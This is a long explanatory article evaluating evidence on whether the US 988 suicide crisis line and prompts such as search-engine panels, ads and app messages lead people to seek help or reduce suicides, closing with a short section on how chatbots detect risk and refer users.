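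The researchers can answer some of this. England also came out of the pandemic but didn't see a similar fall. A general recovery also wouldn't by itself explain why the shortfall was larger where calls grew most. Hannah Wesolowski of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an advocacy group, told the newspaper that the comparisons with England and with older Americans helped persuade her that 988 had contributed. But those comparisons don't account for changes specific to young Americans, such as the new school programmes.

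Other crisis services grew alongside 988. KFF cites a survey of state agencies in which the volume of work by mobile crisis teams had risen by 40% since 2022, while volume at crisis stabilisation centres, which offer short-term stays, had more than doubled. It is hard to say how much of any benefit from these services is due to 988, because its counsellors can send mobile teams but many people reach those teams without calling 988. If the wider system caused the fall in youth suicides, funding it could save lives, but publicising the phone number alone would do much less.

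AJMC reports that the letter warns against firm causal conclusions and names changes in awareness, mental health services and the economy as possible influences. Patel was less cautious in the New York Times story, saying that among young people suicide mortality "is lower than it would have been without the program". The study shows only that suicide mortality is lower than the model predicted, and factors other than 988 could explain the difference. Patel's group began the work after the government ended 988's specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people in July 2025, and Patel has used the findings to argue for continued funding. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't mean the analysis is wrong.

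Jill Harkavy-Friedman, who leads AFSP's research programme, called the results "very heartening" but wants to see them replicated. The working paper by Hansen and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent test so far, and it found no detectable reduction in suicide deaths.

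## Comparing states with difference-in-differences

Patel, Liu and Jena estimated what would have happened without 988 by extending an earlier trend. Hansen and colleagues instead compared states in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from August 2026, testing whether suicides fell more where crisis centres had the most room to improve.

### The estimating equation

A difference-in-differences study with fifty states and many periods usually takes the form of a regression. The simplest version is

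$$Y_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \beta\,(G_s \times P_t) + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $Y_{st}$ is the suicide rate in state $s$ during period $t$.

The state effect, $\alpha_s$, is a constant for each state that captures whatever keeps its suicide rate high or low year after year. These lasting differences can make comparisons between states misleading. *Trends in Crisis Hotline Call Rates and Suicide Mortality* (Kandula et al., 2023) compared 13.6 million calls with 588,122 suicides between 2007 and 2020. In sixteen states, suicide rates were consistently high and call rates were relatively low. Those states may also have more guns, fewer doctors or more isolated residents, so the pattern doesn't show that low call rates cause more suicides. The paper used it to suggest where to advertise the line, not to estimate the line's effect. Including a state effect in the equation removes each state's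 usual rate, so the estimate depends only on changes over time.

The period effect, $\gamma_t$, has one value for each period, the same for every state. It captures anything that changed the whole country's rate at once, such as a recession or the end of a pandemic.

$G_s$ is the state's exposure, meaning how strongly the policy should affect it, measured before the policy begins. $P_t$ is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards, so the product of the two is zero before the launch and equal to the state's exposure from then on. $\beta$ is the extra change in the suicide rate for each additional unit of exposure, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain, including chance.

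Suppose one state missed 40 calls per 10,000 residents before the launch and another missed 10. If $\beta$ is −0.01, the first state's suicide rate fell by 0.3 per 100,000 more than the second's.

Researchers usually check that the states were moving in parallel beforehand with an event study, which estimates a separate $\beta$ for each period before and after the change. The estimates for the earlier periods should be close to zero, because a policy can't prevent deaths before it starts. If they aren't, the states were already drifting apart. Passing this check is reassuring but not conclusive, because a noisy event study can miss a drift large enough to hide a small effect.

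### Better answering, no fewer suicides

Hansen and colleagues measured each state's exposure by what they call its capacity gap, the number of calls that the old network routed to the state and nobody there answered. The launch came with federal money for crisis centres, so it should have made the most difference where the gap was largest.

It did change how centres performed. States with larger gaps later answered more calls in-state, and their in-state answer rates rose. According to KFF's *Demand for 988 Continues to Grow at Third Anniversary*, 42 states answered at least 80% of their calls in May 2025, up from 23 just before the launch.

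But Hansen and colleagues found no detectable reduction in suicide deaths and no statistically significant improvement in broader measures of the population's mental health. They write that their estimates are precise enough to "rule out even modest short-run reductions" in suicide, and conclude that expanding crisis line capacity may not be enough to reduce it.

The improvement in answering makes the result for suicides more informative, because nobody would expect the money to have changed the suicide rate if it had changed nothing at the crisis centres.

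One worry about the exposure measure is that a gap might reflect distress, if rising numbers of desperate callers had overwhelmed the centres in some states. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline 2020 In-State Answer Rates* found that states with more calls did not tend to answer a smaller share of them, which is some evidence that high demand did not cause the low answer rates.

But the number of missed calls still depends on how many people call. A state that gets 100 calls per 10,000 residents and misses 20% of them has the same gap, 20 missed calls per 10,000 residents, as a state that gets 40 and misses half. If suicide trends differ between places where many people call and places where few do, the estimate will partly reflect that difference.

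The result also depends on parallel trends. States whose governments neglected their call centres may have neglected their clinics too. If suicides would have risen faster in those states without 988, the line could have prevented the extra deaths and left the two groups looking the same.

### Benefits that reached every state

The period effects capture any benefit that 988 brought equally to all states, along with the nationwide effects of the economy and the pandemic, so $\beta$ excludes that benefit. Hansen and colleagues could have found the same result even if 988 had prevented one suicide per 100,000 people in every state, regardless of the state's capacity gap.

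Much changed nationwide at the same time. According to KFF's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, calls rose in every state, and by 95% nationally over the first two years. The increase reached 185% in one state, but variation between states affects $\beta$ only to the extent that it followed the capacity gaps. *The 988 suicide hotline* (Baker and Sorensen, 2024) reports that the average wait across calls, texts and chats fell from 2 minutes 52 seconds in December 2021 to 44 seconds a year later.

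Texts and chats may be the most important omission. In 2020, according to Baker and Sorensen, the network had enough capacity for about 85% of calls, but only 56% of texts and 30% of chats. The shortage was worst in the services that young people may prefer. Federal money went into expanding text and chat at national centres because local centres weren't equipped for them. Teenagers could benefit from this equally whether their state's call centre was excellent or poor, and a capacity gap measured in calls doesn't reflect that.

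### Local help, distant help or none

Many of the calls in the capacity gap still reached a counsellor at a backup centre, so closing the gap often replaced a distant counsellor with a local one. That is a much smaller change than getting help instead of none, and nobody has shown that local answering saves lives.

Other callers got no help. KFF reports that 30% of contacts disconnected in May 2022, just before the launch, compared with 9% three years later. These figures include texts, chats and people who ended the contact for their own reasons, so they don't show what share of the missed calls were never answered.

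The mixture dilutes any effect. Suppose a quarter of the calls that a state missed went unanswered and backup centres took the rest. Suppose also that talking to any counsellor cuts a caller's risk of suicide by 10%, and that local knowledge adds nothing. If the state had answered all of these calls itself, the average risk among the callers would have been only 2.5% lower.

The backup system also links the states to one another. When states with large gaps began to answer more of their own calls, they sent fewer to the backup centres, which should have shortened the wait for all other callers who needed a backup, including those in states with small gaps. This reduces the difference between the two groups of states and pushes the estimate towards zero.

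### How small an effect could the comparison detect?

The working paper's abstract gives no figure for "modest", but the number of suicides limits how precise any such study can be. About 123,000 Americans died by suicide in the ten quarters after the launch. If researchers split the country into two halves with equal numbers of suicides and compared the ten quarters before the launch with the ten after, chance alone would give the estimate a margin of error of about ±1.6%. More years of earlier data would reduce that margin somewhat, while real differences between states' trends would increase it.

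The plausible benefit of better local answering is much smaller than 1.6%. Zhu (2025) gives averages for a rough estimate in *Lives on the Line*, an economics honours thesis at Emory University. A typical state without its own funding law had 3,713 calls and 88 suicides a month, and answered 77% of the calls in-state. Raising that share to 90% would bring local counsellors about 490 more calls a month. At two calls per person, these would come from about 2,900 people a year.

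If those people had a yearly suicide risk of 0.3%, as callers to the Veterans Crisis Line did, about nine of them would die by suicide within a year. The state would have more than 1,000 suicides in that time. Preventing all nine deaths would lower the state's total by 0.8%, and preventing one in ten of them would lower it by less than 0.1%.

The Hansen result is therefore good evidence that better local answering does not quickly produce a large fall in a state's suicides. It provides very little evidence on whether a conversation with a counsellor cuts the caller's own risk by a tenth. A benefit of that size would be worth having, but it would be too small to detect amid the ordinary variation in state death counts.

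### Can both 2026 studies be right?

The two studies estimated different quantities. Suppose that 988 reduced the suicide rate in state $s$ by

$$B_s = N + \lambda\,G_s$$

where $N$ is a benefit that every state received and $\lambda\,G_s$ is a further benefit that grows with the capacity gap. Hansen and colleagues estimated only $\lambda$. Patel, Liu and Jena compared the whole country with its own past, so their 11% shortfall in youth suicides combines $N$, the average of $\lambda\,G_s$, and any error in their forecast. If $\lambda$ is close to zero and $N$ is large, both studies can be right.

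Both findings could also be right because they cover different ages. People aged 15 to 34 account for about 29% of American suicides. The 4,372 "fewer deaths" in that group come to about 1,750 a year, or 3.5% of suicides at all ages. If older people gained nothing, the average effect on total suicides would be only 3.5%, and a comparison of states' totals could easily miss some of the differences between states in that effect. This fits Patel's comment in the Harvard Gazette that the impact looked slight across all ages.

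The studies also rank the states differently. Patel, Liu and Jena ranked them by growth in answered calls, which rises when more people call or when centres answer a larger share of calls. Rhode Island answered 98% of its calls in-state in 2020, so it had almost no gap to close, and the launch should have affected it very little by the measure that Hansen and colleagues used. But Scientific American lists it among the ten states where calls grew most, and the JAMA letter treats it as one of the most affected.

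The studies do conflict over the possible dose-response relationship in the JAMA letter, in which youth suicides were furthest below projection in the states where calls grew most. If answering more calls prevented those suicides, there should also have been an extra fall in the states with large gaps, because they answered more calls too, but Hansen and colleagues didn't detect one.

The benefit may go to people who would not otherwise have called, rather than to those whom a backup centre would have helped anyway. That would preserve the dose-response interpretation. Alternatively, the pattern may come from other differences between the states. The Hansen result makes this second explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

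The researchers also disagree about the effect of federal funding. Patel told the Associated Press (carried by Fortune, 2026) that the findings suggest the federal investment led to measurable reductions in young adults' suicides. Hansen and colleagues conclude that capacity alone may not be enough. Their evidence on this question is better because only their study separates capacity from the rest of the launch. If 988 did reduce youth suicides, the more likely causes are the short number, the publicity, and the expansion of texts and chats.

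This way of reconciling the studies requires a large benefit that nobody has measured directly. The benefit would have to be about the same size in most states and far larger for young people than for anyone else. Most of it would also have to occur without growth in calls, since youth suicides were 10.6% below projection even in the states where calls grew least. A forecast that was too high everywhere would produce the same results, as the table shows.

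| If this were true | Would youth suicides be below the forecast? | Would suicides fall more where gaps were large? |
|---|---|---|
| 988 prevented many suicides, equally in every state | Yes | No |
| Better local answering prevented many suicides | Yes | Yes |
| 988 had little effect and the forecast was too high | Yes | No |
| What the studies found | Yes | No |

Together, the two studies are evidence against a large benefit from local answering. We can't tell from them whether there was a large national benefit or the forecast was wrong, but signs of a decline before the launch are a reason to suspect that the forecast was at least partly wrong.

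### State funding

State governments funded 988 at different times and in different amounts, so researchers can compare states in a way the national launch did not allow. Zhu compared the 28 states that passed laws funding 988 or their own crisis centres between July 2021 and December 2023 with the other 22. After a law took effect, calls rose by 4.3% relative to the comparison states. Suicides fell by 0.9%, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 3.0% fall to a 1.2% rise). The laws also had no significant effect on suicides at ages 10 to 34, answer rates or waiting times.

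Zhu suggests that the backup system may weaken states' incentive to answer calls locally, because another centre will eventually take the calls they miss. A state could then spend its money on advertising or training instead.

A law can provide anywhere from a few cents to several dollars per resident, so Zhu also ran the analysis with total funding per resident as the exposure. Each extra dollar per resident was associated with 6.4% more calls and 0.5% fewer suicides. If a state moved from the 25th percentile of funding (78 cents per resident) to the 75th (3.64 dollars), its suicides would fall by about 1.5%.

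That estimate is fragile. Its confidence interval runs from a 1.0% fall to almost zero, and it is statistically significant only when adjusted for federal grants and unemployment. Without the adjustment, the estimate is 0.3%, which chance could easily explain.

The extra calls can't easily account for a 0.5% fall in suicides either. In the typical state, a 6.4% increase is about 240 more calls a month. If each came from a different person with a yearly suicide risk of 0.3%, about 0.7 of each month's new callers would otherwise die by suicide within a year. A 0.5% fall is about 0.46 fewer suicides a month, so the calls would have to prevent nearly two-thirds of those deaths to explain it. Better service for existing callers might explain some of the fall, but states that spent more on 988 may also have spent more on other things that reduce suicide.

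The results for drug overdoses raise the same concern. Zhu found that overdose deaths fell by 5.3% after the funding laws and interprets this as a spillover from 988, which also helps people in a drug crisis. It would be odd for a suicide line to reduce overdoses six times as much as suicides. It seems more likely that something else improved in those states, such as drug treatment.

The result also depends heavily on the statistical method. When states adopt a policy at different times, the ordinary regression partly compares late adopters with states that already have the policy, which can distort the estimate if the policy's effect changes over time. A newer method, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, chooses comparison states according to when each law took effect. In Zhu's data, the ordinary regression estimates 1.7 fewer suicides per state each month, give or take about 3, while the newer method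 estimates 6.3 more, give or take about 15. Neither differs significantly from zero, but together they suggest that the range from −3.0% to 1.2% understates the uncertainty.

An undergraduate thesis with less than a year and a half of data after the launch shouldn't be treated as strong evidence either way. Its result for funding laws agrees with that of Hansen and colleagues, and its result for dollars per resident is a reason to run a larger study. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, a review, also calls for research on how the way states fund 988 affects suicide rates.

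*Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation* (Smith, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned difference-in-differences study of state fees that fund 988. The federal law that created 988 recommends that states fund it with a flat monthly fee on phone bills, as many do for 911. Eight states had adopted a fee by March 2024, and KFF counts twelve in 2026, many of which charge less than 45 cents per line. The study will measure whether a state has a fee and how much the fee raises per resident. Its outcomes include suicide attempts, suicide deaths, and emergency visits for self-harm.

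Fees may be a better test than one-off grants because they bring in money every year. A monthly charge of 30 cents per line raises 3.60 dollars a year, while the median funding in Zhu's data was 1.38 dollars per resident in total. Even so, an effect on deaths may be hard to detect. If the fee states have a quarter of the country's suicides, and researchers compare the three years before the fees with the three years after, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 2.4% and would probably miss a smaller one. The states also chose whether to adopt a fee, and those that did may be more committed to suicide prevention.

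*Small Fees On Your Phone Bill Could Help Prevent Suicides* (Mundell, 2026) reports a new study showing that phone-bill fees help fund crisis lines in a dozen states. Raising money is a necessary step, but it doesn't show that the fees prevent suicides.

### The closure of the LGBTQ+ option

Until July 2025, young LGBTQ+ people who contacted 988 could press 3 or text PRIDE to reach specially trained counsellors. The federal government then closed this option, which had handled about 10% of all 988 contacts. Most studies of crisis lines examine the opening of a service, so a closure is unusual. KFF cites recent reporting that the service may return, and PolicyLab wrote in July 2026 that the government had committed money for some specialised services but had not yet paid it out or put it to use.

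A closure followed by a reopening would be especially informative, because many things could make young people's mental health worsen when the option closed in the summer of 2025, but far fewer could also make it recover when the option reopened.

The interpretation of any harm from the closure depends on where the service's former users went. If they moved to the general line, the harm would show the value of counsellors who understand their situation, whereas if they stopped making contact, it would show the value of having someone to talk to at all. KFF reports that total contacts with 988 were 15% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, but contacts from LGBTQ+ users could still have fallen.

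The option closed nationwide at once, so researchers can't compare states with and without it. They could instead compare states where it had taken a larger share of contacts with states where it had taken a smaller one, or compare LGBTQ+ young people with other people of the same age. Death certificates generally don't record sexual orientation, so the second comparison would have to use surveys or health records and study suicidal thoughts and attempts instead of deaths.

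National death counts are unlikely to reveal even a serious harm. Suppose the option received 60,000 contacts a month, or 720,000 a year, from 360,000 people. At a yearly suicide risk of 0.3%, about 1,080 would die by suicide within a year. If losing the option raised their risk by 10%, about 110 more would die, which is less than 1% of suicides at ages 15 to 34. A stable youth suicide rate after July 2025 would therefore be poor evidence that the closure did no harm.

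### Routing changes and busy periods

The change to location-based routing in September 2024 would allow a more direct test of local answering. States where many residents had out-of-state phone numbers should have gained the most, so researchers could use the share of such residents as the exposure in the same equation. The 988 number stayed the same, so its original launch would interfere less with the comparison. Texts still follow the area code, so their routing should not have improved, and researchers could use them as a further check.

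Studies of individual callers could test whether reaching a counsellor helps, which is the more important question. Hannemann and colleagues have already linked records of calls to the Veterans Crisis Line to health and death records. If sudden bursts of calls leave some veterans without an answer, researchers could compare everyone who called during a burst with everyone who called at a quieter time on similar days. They would have to include callers whether or not they got through, because those who give up may differ in how urgently they need help. The burst would then work like the random prompt in an encouragement trial.

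Such a study would need a lot of callers. Suppose the share of callers who got no answer was 20 percentage points higher during bursts, and an answered call cut the risk of a suicide attempt by 10%. If about 7.7% of callers attempted suicide within a year, as in the study of follow-up letters, the researchers would need about 470,000 callers in each group. The Veterans Crisis Line has received about three million calls through 988 since the launch, according to KFF, but many came from repeat callers, and only some came during bursts. The study might have to combine many years of calls or look only for effects larger than 10%.

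## Whether prompts lead people to contact a crisis line

A prompt can bring someone to a crisis line by telling them it exists or by persuading them to use it. Many people in distress seem to need persuading. In a 2023 survey, Purtle and colleagues found that 47.4% of American adults in serious distress had heard of 988 and 6.0% had used it for themselves. Only 22.3% said they would be very likely to use it if they or a loved one were in crisis.

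Search engines, social networks and charities have tried several kinds of prompt, and usually judge them by how many people see or click on them, which are surrogate outcomes. Even the number of people who then contact a crisis line includes some who would have done so anyway, so measuring a prompt's effect requires a comparison group.

### Panels above search results

When someone enters certain terms related to suicide, search engines show a panel with a crisis line's number above the results. Google launched its panel in 2010, according to *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, a study of what clinicians know about the subject. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) note in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* that the terms that trigger the panel aren't publicly listed, and that some relevant searches don't trigger it.

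Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, used Google and Bing records to study suicide-related searches in Britain, the United States, Taiwan and Hong Kong. They looked at what people clicked on and whether they searched for suicide again. Of the people who clicked on a helpline panel, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper's abstract presents this as a result about displaying panels, but everyone in the comparison chose whether to click.

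The researchers also tried to estimate whether displaying a panel affected which results people clicked. They found no significant effect in their main model, which used only Bing searches. But Bing had panels in the United States and Britain and none in Hong Kong or Taiwan, so the model could hardly separate the effect of a panel from other differences between those places. The standard error was 34, on a scale where an effect of 1 would nearly triple the odds of a click, so the model provides no useful information about the effect of panels.

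A better comparison is between Google and Bing users in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where only Google showed panels. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they later searched for suicide methods or for help. Judging from the published percentages and p-values, the Hong Kong comparison appears to have included only 28 Google users and 23 Bing users. The Taiwanese samples were larger but still too small to rule out a difference of about ten percentage points in either direction.

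Someone who dials the number on the panel may never click on anything, and search logs don't record phone calls. Onie and colleagues cite reports that panels increased calls to the US hotline by 10% in some instances. That would be a large effect for something so cheap, but showing that the panels caused the increase would require a comparison group.

### Search advertisements

Charities can also pay for an advertisement to appear when someone searches for chosen terms. Onie and colleagues report on an American campaign that ran for 16 days in late 2019, using 28 terms and others with similar meanings. People who clicked on the advertisement reached a simple page with a link to the national hotline. Google showed the advertisement 16,505 times, which led to 664 clicks and 101 calls. The advertising cost an average of $13.57 per call.

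The campaign had no comparison group, and many of these people probably saw Google's free panel on the same page. Onie and colleagues argue that clicks on the advertisement show the panel isn't enough. But some callers might have used the panel if the advertisement hadn't been there. If half of the callers would have called anyway, each extra call cost about $27, which could still be good value.

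An advertiser could measure the extra calls by running the advertisement only in randomly chosen areas, but the campaign would have to be much larger. At the hotline's 2017 volume, 101 calls are about 0.15% of what it would have received in 16 days, far too few to detect in the total.

The randomised controlled trial in the paper's title was a second campaign, run in Australia in 2022. The researchers randomised only which page people saw after they clicked, a general one or one tailored to their age. About 25% of visits to the general page and 21% of visits to the tailored pages led to what the researchers counted as engagement. Engagement included spending more than two minutes on the site, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people contacted a crisis line.

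In the Australian campaign, people clicked on 6.3% of the advertisements shown after searches for help, but on only 3.5% of those shown after searches that openly expressed suicidal thoughts. The people in most danger may be the hardest to reach through search advertisements.

### Signs and phones at particular places

At places where several people have died by suicide, the owner or local authority may put up signs with a crisis line's number or install a phone that connects to a counsellor. The phone provides a handoff, a referral that connects the person directly to a human helper instead of only giving a number. These prompts can reach people minutes before they would act, including people who never searched for anything.

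Researchers can count calls from the phone and deaths at the site. Deaths are the outcome that matters, but there are few at any one site. If the authorities put up signs after an unusually bad year, regression to the mean could make the signs look effective. If they add barriers or patrols at the same time, it is hard to tell which measure worked. Some people may also die elsewhere instead. A convincing study would therefore cover many sites and include deaths in the surrounding areas.

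### The Koko trial

Social networks use software to decide who should see a prompt. Tumblr showed an overlay with links to crisis lines when users searched for any of more than 1,300 terms, including slang and deliberate misspellings, according to *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*. Users also got a message from a chatbot run by Koko, which provides safety services to social networks.

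*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a more persuasive referral on Koko's own app, where people post about their troubles and other users reply. The trial randomised 39,450 people who joined in August and September 2017. Machine learning classifiers then flagged posts that suggested a risk of imminent harm, and human moderators checked the uncertain cases. In a separate test, the classifiers flagged 64% of the posts that trained coders had labelled as crises, and 90% of the posts they flagged had that label.

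In the trial, all 1,580 people whose posts were flagged saw a list of crisis resources suited to their country and problem. The 805 in the comparison group then went back to using the app. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the resources, and those who answered "not likely" could open a menu of five common worries and read a few sentences about each. This automated step resembles Crisis Line Facilitation, in which a therapist discusses the patient's worries about calling.

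One message told users that police visits and other active rescues happen in less than 1% of cases. This figure is roughly right for interventions without consent across all calls. But Gould and colleagues found that counsellors sent help without consent in about a quarter of cases where they judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Koko's classifiers were designed to detect people in that kind of danger, so the message may have falsely reassured some of them.

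At least five hours after showing the resources, the app asked people whether they had tried any of them, and 652 answered. Among them, 48.9% of those offered the extra messages said yes, compared with 39.8% of the others, a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). If nobody who didn't answer had used a resource, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra user for about every 23 people flagged.

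This result is promising for a few automated messages, but it depends on what people told the app. Among those who had earlier said they weren't in crisis, 40.7% later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of them had been in crisis. People may instead have said they had "tried" a resource when they had only opened a link. The app had also just encouraged one group to use the resources, which may have made that group more likely to report using them.

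About 17 people in the group offered the messages said they had called a suicide hotline, compared with about 15 in the other group. About 60 people in the first group and 47 in the second named Crisis Text Line. Together, the two services account for 23.7% of the first group and 19.0% of the second, a difference that chance could explain. Others reported using a resource but didn't identify it, so the trial doesn't show clearly whether the messages led more people to contact a crisis line.

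It is also unclear which part of the prompt helped. The app never asked the comparison group how likely they were to use the resources, and that question alone may have made people reconsider. People who explored more of the worries were no more likely to report using a resource. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko, which is another reason to replicate the study.

The trial can't show whether a plain referral works, because everyone got one. Some of the 39.8% of the comparison group who looked for help may have done so because of the list, and others would have done so without it. Telling them apart would require a group that saw no list, but withholding it from people who might be suicidal would be hard to justify.

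### A Dutch trial that counted clicks

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* was modelled on the Koko trial but recorded what people did next. In late 2022, researchers randomised 1,222 people who had taken a self-test on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. All had severe suicidal thoughts, and none had said they were very likely to contact the helpline.

Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. One group then read a message about that reason, with quotations from someone who had sought help and from counsellors, while the other read the site's standard advice. On the last screen, both groups could press a button to leave or one for the helpline. The table compares the results with those from Koko.

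| Trial | Outcome | With tailored messages | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koko app, 652 people | Said they had used any crisis resource | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Koko app, 652 people | Said they had used Crisis Text Line | 18.5% | 14.4% |
| Koko app, 652 people | Said they had used a suicide hotline | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Dutch helpline, 772 people | Pressed the button for the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |

The tailored messages did not increase clicks on the button (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). More than a third of the participants dropped out, slightly more of them from the group with tailored messages. If none of the dropouts clicked the button, the share of participants who clicked it would be 20.0% with the messages and 23.5% without.

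However, people who read the tailored messages rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55). The messages did not change what they did next, which is a reason to be cautious about the Koko result, since it also relies on what people said. Both results could still be right, because Koko users had several hours to seek help and the Dutch trial recorded only immediate clicks. The Dutch comparison group also had to think about their reasons for not calling, unlike the Koko comparison group.

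About a third of both groups pressed the button, but fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. This difference may be the most useful finding, although the researchers weren't testing it. Study volunteers may be more open to help, but the trial had excluded those keenest to call. A final screen with only two choices may have made more difference than the wording of the message, and the helpline could easily test this by randomising who sees that screen.

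### Newer prompts

Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, noted that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social networks automatically send them. They ran a randomised test of a short, single-session exercise built into social media and meant to get more people to use crisis resources. Koko's co-founder was again one of the researchers. The exercise itself might make people feel better, so a drop in distress afterwards wouldn't show that anyone had contacted a crisis line.

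Two of the researchers behind the Koko trial have since worked on ResourceBot, which uses fixed rules to respond to people's worries about services such as 988. It is meant for studies that track suicidal thoughts in real time. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes its development and a usability test, an earlier step than testing whether more people get help.

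Another trial was on RallyPoint, a social network for American service members and veterans. According to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah, it aimed to make users more likely to contact services such as a suicide hotline and planned for 29 participants. With a sample that small, if 40% of one group used a service, about 84% of the other would have to do so for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

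### A song with a phone number for a title

In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title is the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, 988's predecessor. It is about a caller who wants to die. In the video, a young man who is bullied for being gay makes the call and later recovers. The song reached number three in the US charts after Logic performed it at the MTV Video Music Awards that August.

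In *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255"* (2021), Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues examined whether suicides changed after this publicity. They used an interrupted time series of daily calls and suicides from 2010 to 2018, adjusting for events such as celebrity suicides. They used Twitter posts to identify when the song got the most attention, which was in the 3 days after its release, the 28 days after the MTV awards and the 3 days after the Grammy Awards in January 2018.

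Over those 34 days, the line received 9,915 more calls than expected (95% confidence interval 6,594 to 13,236), a rise of 6.9%. There were 245 fewer suicides than expected (36 to 453), a fall of 5.5%. The result for calls is convincing because calls rose after each of the three events, most of all after the MTV awards, and showed a similar pattern when the researchers removed repeat callers.

The result for suicides is much more fragile. None of the three events had a significant effect by itself, although the researchers had decided in advance to combine them. The song also got two smaller bursts of attention, covering eight days in total, when the video came out and when the news reported the rise in calls. When those days were included, the association with suicides was no longer significant, but the association with calls remained.

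Suicides were about 72 above the expected number in those eight days. The excess could be due to chance, but it fits poorly with the idea that the song's story saved lives, because the video tells the story of recovery most fully and its release attracted nearly as many tweets a day as the song's release.

### Could the calls explain the fall in suicides?

The estimates amount to one fewer suicide for every 40 extra calls, far more than the calls could plausibly prevent. Hannemann and colleagues found an annualized suicide rate of 797 per 100,000 in the first month after a call to the Veterans Crisis Line. At that rate, about seven of 9,915 callers would die by suicide within 34 days. Even if the calls had prevented all seven deaths, 238 of the estimated 245 fewer suicides would remain unexplained.

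The uncertainty in the estimates doesn't change this. Even with the highest estimate of extra calls and the lowest estimate of the fall in suicides, about ten of the extra callers would have been expected to die without the call, while suicides fell by 36. The veterans' risk without the call may have been higher because they had already talked to a counsellor, but it would have to have been more than 30 times as high to explain all 245 fewer deaths.

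If the fall in suicides was real, most of it must have come about in some other way. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that the song may have led people to seek other help, such as from their families. It may also have had what researchers call the Papageno effect, in which stories about people who overcome a suicidal crisis protect others. Some randomised trials have found that such stories reduce suicidal thoughts, but those trials don't show whether the stories prevent deaths. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the psychiatrist Alexandra Pitman said in an editorial published with the study that the findings supported the Papageno effect, but that researchers still needed to work out how the song might have helped.

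The message would also have needed a large effect on the people who heard it. If it reached a third of the people at risk, it would have had to cut their suicide risk by about a sixth to lower the national total by 5.5%. That is a lot to expect from even a hit song, so the true effect was probably smaller than the estimate and could have been zero.

The study is better evidence that publicity can increase calls without increasing suicides, although the two often rise together, for example after a celebrity's suicide. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* uses the number of calls to estimate how many people are thinking about suicide. More calls after a campaign can therefore mean that more people are getting help, more people are in distress, or both.

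### Why people don't call

Many people who see a crisis line's number don't want the kind of help it offers. Among the Koko users who were unlikely to use the resources, 53.1% said they just wanted to chat, 42.5% said they feared the police, and 30.7% said their thoughts were too intense. Some also said they didn't trust professionals (19.7%) or had no phone (13.7%).

In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for not contacting the helpline was that people didn't think their problems were serious enough (27%). Another 21% doubted that the helpline could help, and 19% were scared to talk about their feelings. Everyone in the trial had severe suicidal thoughts, so many people in serious danger apparently don't think a crisis line is meant for them.

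Koko's menu didn't address this problem. When its researchers first asked users why they had ignored the crisis resources, about 13% said they weren't in danger or could handle things themselves. The researchers chose not to challenge these answers because they couldn't tell who was mistaken and didn't want to seem dismissive. That was reasonable, but it left out people whom a good prompt might help. A prompt could mention that people don't need to be in immediate danger to call, without disputing anyone's view of their own risk.

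In a 2023 survey of 118 young adults in Oregon with suicidal thoughts, those who had never texted a crisis line mentioned embarrassment and doubts about whether it would work as obstacles, according to MDedge. Still, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that teenagers often avoid help in person because of stigma, poor access and fear that their caregivers will find out, and that they feel more comfortable getting help online or by text.

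Some people may hold back because of an earlier contact with a crisis line. In the survey by Purtle and colleagues, only 7 of the 23 people in serious distress who had used 988 said they would be very likely to use it again. The sample is tiny, but the result contrasts with interviews by Gould and colleagues, in which nearly 98% of callers said their call had helped. Those interviews may have missed many disappointed callers. A better prompt might persuade such people to try again, but the conversation that followed would also need to improve.

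## How AI chatbots detect risk and refer users

A chatbot may have an hour of conversation from which to detect suicide risk, while a search engine has only the few words of a query. The chatbot can also continue the conversation after giving a crisis line's number. This could help people who never type an obvious search term or who need persuading to call. But the chatbot has to identify the few users at risk among a very large number of others, often from indirect remarks.

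Someone who has been asking a chatbot about debts might write that their family would be better off without them. The message doesn't mention suicide, but feeling like a burden can lead to a desire for it, as Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain in *AI and Suicide Prevention*. They wrote this primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal. The response the person sees depends on how the software classifies the message and how the company has decided to handle such messages.

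### Detecting risk

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, detects risk in two ways. Anthropic trains the model that writes the replies to respond to distress with care and to suggest helplines, professionals, friends or family. Separately, a smaller AI model called a classifier scans the conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts and can trigger a banner listing crisis services. The person in this example could therefore get a reply that suggests calling 988 but no banner, or a banner next to a reply that doesn't recognize the risk.

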